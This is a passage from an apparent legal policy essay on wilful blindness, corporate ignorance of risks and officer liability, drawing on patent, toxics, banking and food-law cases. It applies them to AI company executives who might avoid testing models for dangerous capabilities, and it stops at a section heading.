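Companies also have an innocent reason not to search for patents. A complicated electronic product might involve thousands of them, and working out which ones matter can cost more than it is worth. That makes it hard to infer a motive from the lack of a search. A written instruction telling an engineer not to read something they already have open is stronger evidence of motive.

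The patent evidence therefore shows convincingly that companies respond to a penalty for knowing by telling staff not to look, but less convincingly that staff obey. Karshtedt (2018), in *Enhancing Patent Damages*, calls discouraging people from reading patents a "perverse effect" of the current rules and proposes that companies should also risk higher damages for a reckless failure to search. The patent cases also differ from AI testing in who decides whether to look. The company usually pays the damages, so its lawyers can ban all staff from reading patents even if no particular executive has something to hide.

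### Toxic products that nobody tested

Wendy Wagner argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that US tort law gives manufacturers a reason not to study the long-term dangers of what they sell. To win a lawsuit, someone with cancer has to show that the manufacturer's chemical can cause that cancer and probably caused theirs. This usually takes animal experiments or studies of exposed workers, which the manufacturer is best placed to fund. If nobody does the research, the claim is likely to fail.

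Strict liability usually gives people a good reason to investigate, but it has a serious problem when a victim needs the company's research to prove that the company caused the harm. In that case, ignorance reduces what the company pays. AI developers could benefit in the same way if nobody else could tell whether their models had helped with an attack.

In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency reviewed nearly 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in quantities of more than a million pounds a year. It found that 43% had no publicly available results from basic toxicity tests, and only 7% had a full set. US chemical law at the time did little to fill these gaps. The agency generally couldn't order tests until it had shown that a chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it. Companies also had to report evidence of substantial risks, which gave them another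 reason not to test.

These figures don't show that companies avoided testing because of liability. Tests cost money, and a company that pays for them may also help every competitor that sells the same chemical. The EPA was counting public data, and companies may have known more than they published. When the agency offered in 1991 to cap penalties for companies that handed over risk information they should already have reported, it received more than 10,000 studies and reports that neither it nor the public had seen.

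Wagner's argument is therefore better evidence of what the law encourages than of what any particular manager was thinking. Still, the ignorance Wagner describes can protect a company more than ignorance of patents does. A company that avoids reading patents still has to pay ordinary damages for infringement, while one whose product nobody has studied may pay nothing.

### Weak controls and who gets punished

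Company accounting offers a closer parallel with the accountable executive. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of US public companies to assess whether their internal controls would prevent serious accounting errors, and the chief executive and chief financial officer must personally sign certifications. These executives can't leave the subject entirely to others, but they have some say over how hard the company looks for weaknesses.

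*Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) examined companies that had to correct their published accounts because of errors that pointed to weak controls. Some had disclosed the weaknesses beforehand, while others had not. Shareholder lawsuits and the departure of senior managers and auditors were more likely at the companies that had disclosed them. The study found no evidence that companies were treated more harshly for having kept quiet.

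The proposed explanation is that the earlier disclosure makes it hard for managers to claim they did not know about the problem. A manager who has seen this happen at other companies might reasonably look less hard for problems. But the companies that disclosed weaknesses may also have had worse ones, in which case we should expect more lawsuits and departures anyway. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but can't rule it out.

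The study also measures the downside of disclosing weaknesses, not of looking for them. In earlier work, Rice and Weber (2012) found that only a minority of companies in this position had reported their weak controls at the time. The others may have missed the weaknesses, or found them and said nothing, and their annual reports don't show which.

### Finding out without writing it down

Someone can also learn about a danger but keep it out of writing. Unlike a person who avoids learning about it, they can still deal with the danger, but the lack of a record makes it harder for anyone else to learn from it or to prove later who knew.

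Legal privilege gives US companies a reason to do this. Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers when the purpose is legal advice. A related rule gives some protection to documents created because the company expects a lawsuit. After a company is hacked, its lawyers often hire the technical investigators themselves so that the investigation looks like part of the legal advice.

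For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to cybersecurity breaches, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to write a formal report, or to leave out recommendations for preventing another attack, and restricted who could see the findings. The lawyers were responding to a real risk that courts would order companies to hand over these reports. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on its 2019 breach, because the bank would probably have commissioned a similar report even without the prospect of a lawsuit.

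These interviews give better evidence of motive than the missing chemical tests do, because lawyers explained why they gave the advice. But we can't tell from interviews exactly how common the practice is, and the people who agree to be interviewed may not be typical. The interviews also don't show that companies remained ignorant of how the hackers got in, because whoever had investigated could tell the client over the phone.

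An officer who learns by phone that a model can break into corporate networks knows it as well as one who reads it in a report. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that attorney-client privilege protects what an employee tells the company's lawyer, but not the underlying facts, so a lawyer for the victims can still ask the officer under oath what the officer knew about the model. Without a document, however, the officer can more easily forget or lie.

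Avoiding records can also hurt an honest officer, who may later be unable to show that they heard a warning and spent a month fixing the problem. Managers under the UK banking regime keep records partly for this reason. If a problem was discussed only by phone, the company also loses what it learned when the people on the call leave.

Insurers could push companies to learn about AI risks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report, a written account of what went wrong and why, before they settle a major claim involving AI. The prospect of a payout would then give companies a reason to document failures, although their lawyers would still worry about who else might obtain the report.

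### Meta's research on children

In September 2025, current and former Meta employees accused the company of suppressing research into the dangers of virtual reality for children. They gave documents to Congress, and two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee. They alleged that Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on sensitive subjects after another former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal studies in 2021.

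The allegations involve both kinds of avoidance. Blocking a study keeps the company from finding something out. *The Washington Post* also reported guidance that suggested describing findings in vaguer terms and involving lawyers in research so that privilege would cover it. In one case, a boy in Germany told researchers that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. Sattizahn said that a manager ordered the recording and the notes destroyed. If that is true, the company lost the record, but the researchers and the manager still knew what the boy had said.

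Meta denied the accusations and said the employees had picked a few examples to fit a false story. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. It also said privacy law requires it to delete data about children under 13 collected without a parent's consent. Both replies have some force, but neither disproves the accusations. For example, a company can approve 180 studies and still block the few that worry it most.

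A court ruling the following month supported part of the employees' account. In a case the District of Columbia brought over harm to teenagers on Meta's platforms, a judge ruled that the company could not use privilege to withhold certain communications in which its lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit findings. The judge relied on an exception for legal advice that helps a client commit a crime or fraud. A judge can apply this exception without deciding that a fraud took place. Meta said that these were normal conversations between lawyers and a client, and that nobody had deleted any findings.

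In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law, and a Los Angeles jury found the company negligent in a case brought by a young user. The verdicts concerned what Meta's products did to young people and what the company told the public about those products. Neither jury had to decide whether lawyers had stopped the virtual reality researchers from learning something.

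The Meta case is therefore better evidence that lawyers influenced research and records than that executives managed to stay ignorant. It also shows how hard it is to identify the rule responsible. Lawyers may have feared liability based on what the company knew, but Haugen's leak had also badly damaged Meta's reputation, and executives could have wanted fewer embarrassing studies even if no court ever saw them.

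### Where liability made people look

Liability has also sometimes encouraged investigation. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) found that US manufacturers facing higher liability costs generally spent more on research into their products, except where those costs were very high. This is a reason not to assume that liability always makes companies avoid knowledge. But product research covers much more than looking for dangers, and a company can spend heavily on a safer design without wanting to know how dangerous the old one was.

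California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, reverses the rule that worried Wagner. Businesses have to warn people before exposing them to listed chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm, unless the exposure is low enough. If somebody sues, the business has to prove that the exposure was low enough. A company without data is therefore at a disadvantage, which gives it a good reason to test any product it wants to sell without a warning. But many companies put a warning on the product instead, because that costs less than testing.

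Contaminated land may be the best counter-example. Under the US Superfund law of 1980, the current owner of a polluted site can be liable for cleaning it up even if someone else polluted it. In 1986 Congress added a defence for buyers who had made appropriate inquiries and had no reason to know about the contamination. Environmental assessments then became a routine part of buying commercial property. In 2002 Congress also protected buyers who found contamination and bought the land anyway, as long as they met conditions such as taking reasonable steps to stop continuing leaks.

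A land buyer whose assessment finds a problem can back out of the purchase or negotiate a lower price. An AI company officer who finds a dangerous capability in the company's main product cannot avoid the problem so easily. It is also fairly simple to check whether a land buyer commissioned an assessment from a qualified professional.

Even here, people tend to investigate only as much as the defence requires. The standard first assessment involves old records, interviews and a site visit, but usually no soil or water samples. If it turns up something suspicious, the buyer may want to drill. The seller may refuse, because if the sale falls through, the seller will still own the land and will know what is in it.

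## What the law of wilful blindness catches and what it misses

The doctrine of wilful blindness applies only to people who already suspected a particular fact. A court can use it against an officer who had good reason to think a model was dangerous and deliberately avoided confirming it. It is much harder to use against an officer who arranged things so that nobody would raise the suspicion. The doctrine is narrower than the rule for land buyers, who lose a defence if they skip the environmental assessment, whatever they suspected about the soil.

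### A car from Tijuana

A stranger in a Tijuana bar tried to sell marijuana to Charles Jewell and a friend, and when they declined, he offered to pay them to drive a car into the United States. The friend refused. Jewell looked the car over, found nothing worrying, and took the job, reasoning that if he couldn't find anything, the police wouldn't either. Customs agents found 110 pounds of marijuana between the trunk and the back seat.

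In *U.S. v. Jewell* (1976), prosecutors had to prove that Jewell knew about the drugs, and he testified that he didn't. The jury could have decided that he was lying, but there was also evidence that he had noticed a secret compartment and left it alone so that he could deny knowing what was inside. The trial judge told the jury to convict even if Jewell didn't know about the drugs, as long as his ignorance came entirely from "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the conviction by nine votes to four.

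The majority reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge. It also reasoned that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are less than certain of, so awareness of a high probability can count as knowledge. For this second point, the court relied on section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, which treats a person as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists and do not actually believe it is false.

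The Code's test does not mention avoidance. Its official comment describes a person who is aware that a fact probably exists and "does not satisfy himself that it does not in fact exist". An officer who thought a researcher's warning was probably right and never answered the email could meet that description.

Judge Anthony Kennedy objected in dissent that the instruction to Jewell's jury left out important parts of the Code's test. It did not require jurors to find that Jewell was aware of a high probability that the car contained drugs, or tell them to acquit if he actually believed it did not. The Ninth Circuit's *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, a later model instruction, includes both points and requires that the defendant deliberately avoided the truth. It tells jurors not to find knowledge if the defendant was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish".

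### A copied deep fryer

The Supreme Court set out its own version of the doctrine in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case. A Hong Kong company, Pentalpha, wanted to supply deep fryers to an American firm. It bought a fryer made by the French company SEB, copied everything except the cosmetic features, and hired a lawyer to check whether the design infringed any US patents. It did not tell the lawyer that the design was a copy. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote to Pentalpha that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found.

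According to the opinion on FindLaw, the court required that the defendant personally think it highly likely that the fact is true and take "deliberate actions" to avoid finding out. The justices rejected the lower court's test of "deliberate indifference" to a known risk because it accepted too low a probability and required no active effort to avoid knowing. Neither recklessness nor negligence is enough to establish wilful blindness.

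Pentalpha lost anyway. Its chief executive, John Sham, held many US patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually carry no US patent markings, yet the company had copied a fryer bought in Hong Kong. The justices found his silence towards the lawyer even more telling, because they could think of no motive for it except to "manufacture a claim of plausible deniability".

Under the Model Penal Code, a weak test that finds no danger protects the officer who ordered it only if they really believe the result. *Global-Tech* shows how the inquiry itself can become evidence against the person who commissioned it. Suppose a researcher has seen a model break into a practice network with a particular set of tools. An officer who then orders an evaluation without those tools, and doesn't tell the evaluators what the researcher saw, is doing roughly what Sham did. An officer who approves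 the company's usual token budget without comment is in a safer position, because following the usual practice doesn't look suspicious.

Simons (2022) expects the Supreme Court's endorsement to encourage wider use of wilful blindness in civil and criminal law, but argues that the court glossed over real differences between versions of the test. One difference that could decide an AI case is whether inaction is enough. The Code can catch an officer who does nothing about a probable danger, but a court that takes "deliberate actions" literally might require proof that the officer cancelled something, gave an order, or withheld a fact.

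### A ship carrying bananas

English lawyers often speak of "blind-eye knowledge", after Admiral Nelson, who supposedly put a telescope to his blind eye at the battle of Copenhagen to avoid seeing a signal that he knew would order him to stop fighting. The leading modern case is the House of Lords' decision in *Manifest Shipping Company Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Ltd (Star Sea)* (2001).

The Star Sea left Nicaragua in May 1990, and two days later a fire started in its engine-room workshop. The crew's extinguishers failed. After about two and a half hours the master tried to smother the fire with carbon dioxide, but that failed too. The insurers refused to pay, arguing that the owners had turned a blind eye to the master's incompetence and to defective dampers, the flaps that should have sealed in the gas. Other ships in the same group had already had serious engine-room fires.

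The Law Lords sided with the owners. Lord Clyde said that blind-eye knowledge requires at least suspecting a truth that you don't want to know and refuse to investigate, and nobody had found that the owners suspected a problem with the master or the dampers. Lord Scott added that the suspicion must be "firmly grounded and targeted on specific facts". He warned that courts would otherwise be punishing negligence as if it were blind-eye knowledge.

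The earlier fires gave a careful owner good reason to check every ship, but they did not show what this owner suspected about the Star Sea. An AI company whose last model turned out to be good at hacking is in a similar position when it releases the next one. The earlier result is stronger evidence in the AI case, because a new model usually keeps its predecessor's abilities and adds to them, whereas one ship's broken damper is weak evidence about another's. A court could reasonably find that an officer who had read the last model's results had a specific suspicion about its successor. If the company had tested neither model, the officer would have had no such results to read.

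### Are the wilfully blind as guilty as those who know?

Judges usually justify the doctrine by saying that the wilfully blind are as culpable as people who know. Kennedy, by then on the Supreme Court, doubted this in his lone dissent in *Global-Tech*. He said it isn't obvious that a lawyer who avoids learning that a client will lie in court is as bad as one who knowingly arranges the lie, and he thought legislators should decide.

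Lawyers are a good test case for wilful blindness because they stay ignorant as part of their job. *Contrived Ignorance* (Luban, 1999) describes how criminal defence lawyers rarely ask clients whether they did it. They ask what evidence the police might have, and cut off a client who seems too eager to confess. Luban distinguishes foxes, who mean to go ahead whatever the truth is and stay ignorant to have a defence, from ostriches, who stay ignorant because they would find it hard to go ahead if they knew. The fox seems as guilty as somebody who knows, while the ostrich has at least some conscience.

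An officer who would release a model regardless of the test result is a fox, and one who would postpone the launch after a bad result is an ostrich. The distinction is hard to apply because a jury has to guess which kind of officer it is judging. Criminal law also tends not to punish people for what they would have done. A vandal who would have committed a terrorist attack given the chance, for example, is still guilty only of vandalism.

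Hellman (2009), in *Willfully Blind for Good Reason*, asks whether the decision to stay ignorant was justified. On this view, a defence lawyer can have good reasons not to find out whether a client is telling the truth, and so can a doctor whose patient reports pain, but a drug courier has none. However, an officer can nearly always cite delay or expense as a reason not to run a test. The court would then have to decide whether the test justified the delay or expense, which is close to what it would decide in a negligence case.

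The most developed defence of the doctrine is Sarch's *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), which argues that people who realise they are about to create a risk have a duty to find out more about it. On this view, Jewell was wrong both to drive across the border knowing that he might be carrying drugs and to fail to check properly beforehand. Both failures show disregard for the same interests, and Sarch argues that together they sometimes show as much disregard as knowingly carrying the drugs would have. This is most likely when checking would have been easy and there was no good reason not to check. Sarch accepts that some wilfully ignorant people are less culpable than people who know.

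The claim that refusing to find out is as culpable as knowing looks much stronger for quick tests and strong suspicions than for slow tests and weak ones. Suppose one officer releases a model after reading that it is dangerous, while another thinks there is a 70% chance that it is dangerous, refuses a test, and releases it anyway. The second officer takes 70% of the risk that the first does, so for the two to be equally guilty, refusing the test has to account for the rest of the second officer's guilt. That seems easy to accept if the test would have taken an afternoon, but it's less clear if it would have taken three weeks. If the officer thought the chance was only 20%, refusing would have to account for most of their guilt. These numbers are only a rough guide, since guilt isn't really measured in percentages. But proper dangerous-capability evaluations are often slow, and the claim is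 weaker in those cases.

Agule, in *Review of Alexander Sarch's Criminally Ignorant*, asks why the law should pretend that a wilfully blind defendant knew. It could instead convict Jewell of recklessly transporting drugs and give him a longer sentence for refusing to check. If there is no such offence, as seems to be the case for Jewell's conduct, then courts are convicting people by giving "knowingly" a meaning it doesn't have in ordinary use, which raises a problem of fair warning.

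Agule also thinks that adding up wrongs would justify too many convictions. Suppose Jewell had picked up the car in Ensenada, over 100 kilometres from the border, with no way of finding the drugs, and had worried several times on the way that the car contained them. He would have passed up many chances to stop, so his total disregard might equal that of somebody who knew. But it would be strange to convict him of knowing when he had only been reckless for longer.

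Greenberg's *Review of Criminally Ignorant* asks why wilful ignorance should be an excuse in the first place. Suppose a shopkeeper buys suspiciously cheap trainers without asking where they came from, and they turn out to be stolen. The shopkeeper bought them to make a profit, not because of ignorance, so ignorance is no excuse. Similarly, an officer who releases a model to meet a launch date can't blame the release on not knowing. This argument works well for foxes, who would have released the model anyway, but badly for ostriches, who would have stopped after seeing a bad result and so released it partly through ignorance.

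Husak and Callender, in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, object that treating ignorance as knowledge strains the principle that people should be punished only under a law that covers what they did. They would make failing to find out a separate offence. This seems the most natural solution for AI, since legislators writing a new rule don't have to stretch the meaning of "knowledge". The dispute would also shift from what the officer believed to what the officer was required to check.

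### Three officers at an AI company

Suppose a law made it a crime for an officer to knowingly release a model that can break into a corporate network without human help. Three officers at different companies each release such a model, and none has seen a test result showing that it can do this.

| What the officer did | Believed the model was probably dangerous? | Deliberately avoided finding out? | Would the doctrine apply? |
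|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled an evaluation after a researcher's specific warning | Yes, if the officer took the warning seriously | Yes, by cancelling | Probably |
| Never funded a team that could have raised a warning | Had only a general idea that models can be dangerous | Perhaps, but not to avoid any particular fact | Very unlikely |
| Received only summaries filtered by lawyers | Depends on what the summaries revealed | Yes, if the officer asked for the filter for this reason | Depends on who set up the filter and why |

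The officer who cancelled the evaluation is the most likely to be found wilfully blind. The researcher had warned of a specific fact, the evaluation would have tested it, and the officer's decision to cancel is dated. That satisfies both the English requirement of a targeted suspicion and the active step required by *Global-Tech*.

A conviction is still far from certain. A warning shows what the researcher believed, but the officer may have thought the researcher was wrong. If the researcher had written that there was a one-in-four chance of danger, the officer could agree completely and still not believe in a high probability. Releasing the model might be reckless, but this law requires knowledge. The officer could also say that the evaluation was too expensive. Under the Ninth Circuit's later decision in *United States v. Heredia* (2007), prosecutors don't have to prove that the defendant's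 motive for avoiding the truth was to have a defence, but a jury that believed the officer was only saving money might not see skipping the evaluation as avoidance.

If the law instead punished officers for knowingly causing harm, the Code would require proof that the officer was practically certain the harm would result. Its high-probability test covers only existing facts, such as what a model can do, and not what someone later does with the model. Practical certainty would be very hard to prove, even against an officer who had read a full report.

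Like most AI executives, an officer who never funded the safety team probably knows in a general way that advanced models might help hackers, but Lord Scott explicitly excluded such speculative worries. The officer may also have set the budget a year before the model existed, when there was no fact about it to avoid learning. Repeatedly turning down requests for the team would look worse, particularly if one of them said what the team expected to find. But a company without a safety team has few people to write such requests.

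The English High Court case *Stanford International Bank Ltd v HSBC Bank Plc* (2020) shows how far this protection goes. HSBC ran accounts for Stanford International Bank, which turned out to be a huge Ponzi scheme, and Stanford's liquidators alleged that HSBC had an ingrained culture of not finding things out. The judge struck out the claim that this was dishonest. He said it matters whether someone failed to ask because they foolishly suspected nothing or because they didn't want to know. "Simply being very bad at what you should be doing is not dishonesty", he concluded, and the liquidators had not alleged that anyone at HSBC suspected a fraud and decided not to look.

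An officer who has no safety team may prevent more knowledge than one who cancels a single evaluation. After a cancelled evaluation, the researcher can still complain, try again, or talk to a regulator. Without a team, nobody may notice the danger until an attacker does. Yet the doctrine is more lenient towards the officer with no team, because it requires suspicion of a fact, and that officer has avoided the warnings that would raise suspicion.

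In *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, Sarch (2017) tries to close this gap. Sarch argues that lawyers, accountants and other professionals have an incentive to let themselves remain ignorant of fraud, and that criminal law lacks the tools to counteract it. Sarch proposes that repeatedly and recklessly allowing your own ignorance to continue could sometimes count as knowledge. An officer who refused to fund a safety team in three successive budgets, while releasing three increasingly capable models, might then be liable. This is only a proposal, and it seems open to Agule's objection about the long drive from Ensenada.

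The officer who reads summaries may or may not be wilfully blind. If the company's lawyers set up the filter years ago to protect privilege, and the summaries report no serious problems in testing, the officer has probably done nothing to avoid the truth and actually believes the model is safe. Trusting the summaries may be careless, but carelessness does not amount to wilful blindness.

But suppose the officer told the lawyers to remove any statement that a model could carry out an attack. That is a deliberate step, and it suggests that the officer expected someone to write such a statement. Unlike Sham, who kept facts from his lawyer to get a reassuring letter, this officer has the lawyers withhold facts from the officer. A summary that says only "counsel is reviewing certain cyber results" falls between these two extremes. It might make an attentive officer suspicious, but a prosecutor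 would still have to prove what the officer thought those results were.

The main difficulty is proving why the filter exists, because the messages that would show this are between the officer and the company's lawyers, and privilege may keep them from the court. In the liability model, *w*, the probability that a court treats ignorance as knowledge, would be highest for the officer who cancelled an evaluation and close to zero for the one who never funded a team. An officer who understands this will prefer to avoid knowledge early and by general policy.

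### What a company knows when no employee knows it

Large companies can also stay ignorant by accident, because each employee knows only some of the facts. One engineer may know that a model finds security flaws, another that it can write code to exploit them, and a third that some customers can switch off the safeguards. If none of them talks to the others, it is unclear whether the company knows that it is selling a hacking tool.

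In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank had to report cash withdrawals above that amount but did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew, so if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction, observing that corporations divide knowledge among their staff and could otherwise escape liability by doing so, and upheld the bank's conviction on 31 counts.

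The federal appeals court in Washington rejected this idea in a 2010 case about false claims for government money, *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.*, because it would let a plaintiff prove a guilty mind by combining pieces of innocent knowledge held by people who had never met. Other courts have refused to use it to prove intent to deceive investors. Some lawyers read the Bank of New England case narrowly, because there was also evidence that individual employees knew the withdrawals had to be reported.

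Prosecutors have had more success relying on employees' combined knowledge where the company had a specific duty. After a gas pipeline in San Bruno, California, exploded in 2010 and killed eight people, prosecutors charged Pacific Gas and Electric with knowingly and wilfully breaking pipeline safety rules. A federal judge allowed them to rely on the combined knowledge of its employees, reasoning that the company had a legal duty to prevent the violations. A jury convicted the company in 2016. If an AI developer had a legal duty to assess its models for dangerous capabilities, prosecutors could make a similar argument about the combined knowledge of its engineers.

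English courts are stricter about combining the knowledge of different employees. The judge in the HSBC case held that a court cannot find a bank dishonest by adding together what its honest employees knew. The Court of Appeal agreed, and Gatehouse Chambers' *Corporate Dishonesty* (2021) quotes its reasoning that the size of the company makes no difference. Anyone alleging blind-eye knowledge has to show that at least one person had it.

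Even where the American rule applies, it attributes the engineers' knowledge only to the company, not to the accountable executive. It could still affect the executive indirectly. A company that will be treated as knowing what its staff know gains little from keeping that knowledge scattered, and has a reason to bring it together in time to act on it. That helps only if the company's interest prevails over the executive's.

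### Convicting an executive who did not know

Strict liability for a company does not normally extend to its managers. Clyde & Co (2024) describes a UK Supreme Court case in which a company had infringed a trade mark, which a company can do unknowingly. The court held that the directors would share the liability only if they knew the essential facts that made the company's act wrongful, or turned a blind eye to them. A law that made AI companies strictly liable for attacks could therefore still leave their executives with an incentive not to learn about the risks.

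American food and drug law is the main exception. Joseph Dotterweich ran a small company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some were mislabelled or below strength. Dotterweich took no personal part in the shipments, but the jury convicted him, and in 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. The Court held that Congress had put the burden on people who stand "in responsible relation to a public danger", since customers can't protect themselves. Lawyers now call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine.

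*United States v. Park* (1975) applied it to a much larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse, wrote to Park, and found more signs of rodents when they returned. Park said he had passed the problem to people he trusted, as most presidents of large companies would have done. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, for which he had been fined $250. It held that the law gives such officers a duty to seek out and fix violations and, above all, to put measures in place that prevent them. Prosecutors had to show that Park had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and failed to do so.

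The doctrine allows officers to argue in their defence that they were powerless to prevent the violation, and if they produce some evidence of this, prosecutors have to disprove it. Courts take "powerless" literally. In *United States v. Starr* (1976), an officer of a food company blamed mice that had fled into the warehouse from a newly ploughed field, and a janitor who had ignored instructions to deal with them. The court upheld the conviction because a careful officer should have foreseen the mice and checked on the janitor.

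None of the three AI officers could rely on ignorance under this standard, because each had the power to order a test and stop the release. The officer who never funded a team would probably do worst, having put no preventive measures in place. A serious evaluation would not guarantee a defence, but an officer who had used the best available methods as fully as possible and still missed the danger could try to argue that nobody could have prevented the violation.

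Executives can go to prison without proof that they knew of the violation. In 2010, eggs from Quality Egg, an Iowa company that Jack DeCoster owned and his son Peter helped to run, caused a nationwide outbreak of salmonella. Both men pleaded guilty to misdemeanours as responsible officers. Prosecutors accepted that they had found nobody at the company who knew the eggs it sold were contaminated. Tests of the barns had found salmonella for several years, but the company hadn't tested its eggs. Each man received three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

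The DeCosters argued that the constitution forbids imprisoning people for something they didn't know about, and in 2016 an appeals court rejected this by two votes to one. The majority emphasised what the men had failed to do, and one of its judges wrote separately that the doctrine requires at least negligence, which he thought the record showed. The dissenting judge would not have allowed prison without proof of a guilty mind. The case therefore gives weaker support for imprisoning a completely careful executive than its result might suggest.

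Other consequences can be worse than three months in prison. In 2007 three executives of Purdue Frederick pleaded guilty as responsible officers over the misleading marketing of the painkiller OxyContin. They did not admit knowing about the wrongdoing, but together they paid $34.5 million, and the government barred them from federal health programmes for years.

Knowledge still matters under this doctrine, even though prosecutors don't have to prove it. Prosecutors have limited time and tend to choose cases with ignored warnings, such as Park's, and judges can consider what an officer knew at sentencing. Intent to mislead can also turn the misdemeanour into a felony. An executive could still prefer not to receive a letter about rats, but would gain far less from not knowing than under a rule that punishes only those who know.

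The doctrine also needs a clear violation. Food law defines adulterated food, and an inspector can photograph rat droppings. There is no similar definition for AI models, so before prosecutors could charge an officer, legislators would have to define what officers must prevent, perhaps the release of a model that hasn't had a required evaluation or that exceeds a set level of capability.

Liability for responsible officers may also tempt executives to avoid authority instead of knowledge. Park was liable because he had the power to fix the warehouse. An AI executive who fears the same liability might give release decisions to a committee, so that no single person has the power to stop a release. Requiring the company to name in advance one officer with that power would prevent this.

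## How the UK makes named bank managers responsible

Senior UK bankers used to be able to avoid blame for a failure by telling regulators that nobody had informed them about it or that a committee had made the decision. In July 2012 Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, after it emerged that traders at several banks had manipulated Libor, an interest rate that set the cost of loans around the world. The commission's *Changing banking for good* (2013) concluded that top bankers had dodged accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making".

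The Commission thought some of the ignorance was deliberate. It wrote that senior executives knew they would not be punished for what they could not see and "promptly donned the blindfolds". Executives who couldn't claim ignorance argued that everybody had taken part in the decision. The Commission called this the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which all the suspects took part in the murder.

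Regulators could already fine senior bankers or ban them from the industry, but they rarely managed to show which banker was responsible for what. Andrew Tyrie, the MP who chaired the Banking Commission, complained of an "accountability firewall" in the UK Parliament's *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good* (2013).

The Commission also found that the executives who best understood a bank's risks sometimes had no access to the board, and that whistleblowing was rare even during years of blatant Libor rigging. It wanted the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit to have direct access to the board, and one named director, usually the chairman, to oversee whistleblowing. Banks must now give that job to a non-executive director, so that employees can raise a concern with the board without going through the executive whose area it involves.

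The government endorsed the Commission's main findings, and in December 2013 Parliament passed a law that led to the Senior Managers Regime for banks. Regulators extended the regime to insurers in 2018 and to most other financial firms in 2019.

### Putting a name to each responsibility

Two regulators run the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, tries to keep banks from failing, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. Together they list senior management functions, such as chief executive, chief risk officer and chief operations officer. A bank needs the regulators' approval before it appoints anyone to these posts, although a 2026 bill would let them accept a notification instead for some posts, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026).

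Every senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, a formal document setting out what that person answers for. Some of these duties come from a standard list that a bank must assign to someone, such as responsibility for its defences against financial crime. A catch-all function covers anyone else who has overall charge of an important activity.

The bank must also keep a responsibilities map, which describes how the bank is run, who reports to whom, and how the individual statements fit together. Regulators can check the map for gaps before anything has gone wrong, when nobody yet knows which responsibility will lead to trouble.

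A bank can still make decisions by committee, and a senior manager can still delegate work, but the named manager remains responsible. Managers therefore can't avoid responsibility by saying that the decision was collective (the Orient Express defence). However, a manager named on the responsibilities map can still say that nobody told them.

### What the named manager must do

The duty of responsibility, in section 66A(5) of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, addresses that excuse. Simmons & Simmons' *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* sets out its three conditions: the firm broke a regulatory requirement, the senior manager was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach happened, and the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

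None of these conditions refers to what the manager knew. The test is close to the one for negligence, except that the manager's job is written down in advance, which makes it harder to dispute later who was careless.

The duty has an important limit, which is that it applies only once the firm has broken a rule. A manager who skips an obvious check and gets lucky has not breached it. The conduct rules partly fill this gap, because regulators can enforce them against an individual even if the firm has done nothing wrong. Basic rules apply to most staff and require, for example, due skill, care and diligence. Senior managers have four more:

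| Rule | What the senior manager must do | Effect on the incentive to look |
|---|---|---|
| SC1 | Take reasonable steps to ensure effective control of their part of the business | Encourages looking, since it is hard to control what you know nothing about |
| SC2 | Take reasonable steps to ensure that it complies with regulation | Encourages looking |
| SC3 | Delegate only to suitable people, and oversee them effectively | Encourages checking what subordinates report |
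| SC4 | Disclose information of which the regulators would reasonably expect notice | Makes bad news more costly to have |

Under SC4, which Doyle Clayton's *How senior management in regulated finance can comply with dual regulation* describes as very broad, managers can't wait for a regulator to ask before disclosing a problem. SC4 has the same drawback as the mandatory disclosure that Polinsky and Shavell analysed. Managers may have to report a serious problem only if they find it, so SC4 alone would give them a reason to look less. It works only because other rules make the failure to look a breach too.

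Lawyers disagree about how much of the business each manager has to control. DWF's *Consumer Duty enforcement* (2022) argues that SC1 and SC2 extend beyond what is in the statement of responsibilities. If they covered only the statement, a manager could avoid having to learn about many problems by negotiating a short one when they take the job. The map should prevent this by showing that a responsibility is missing, but only if the bank or its regulator has recognised the risk.

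### When not knowing is the breach

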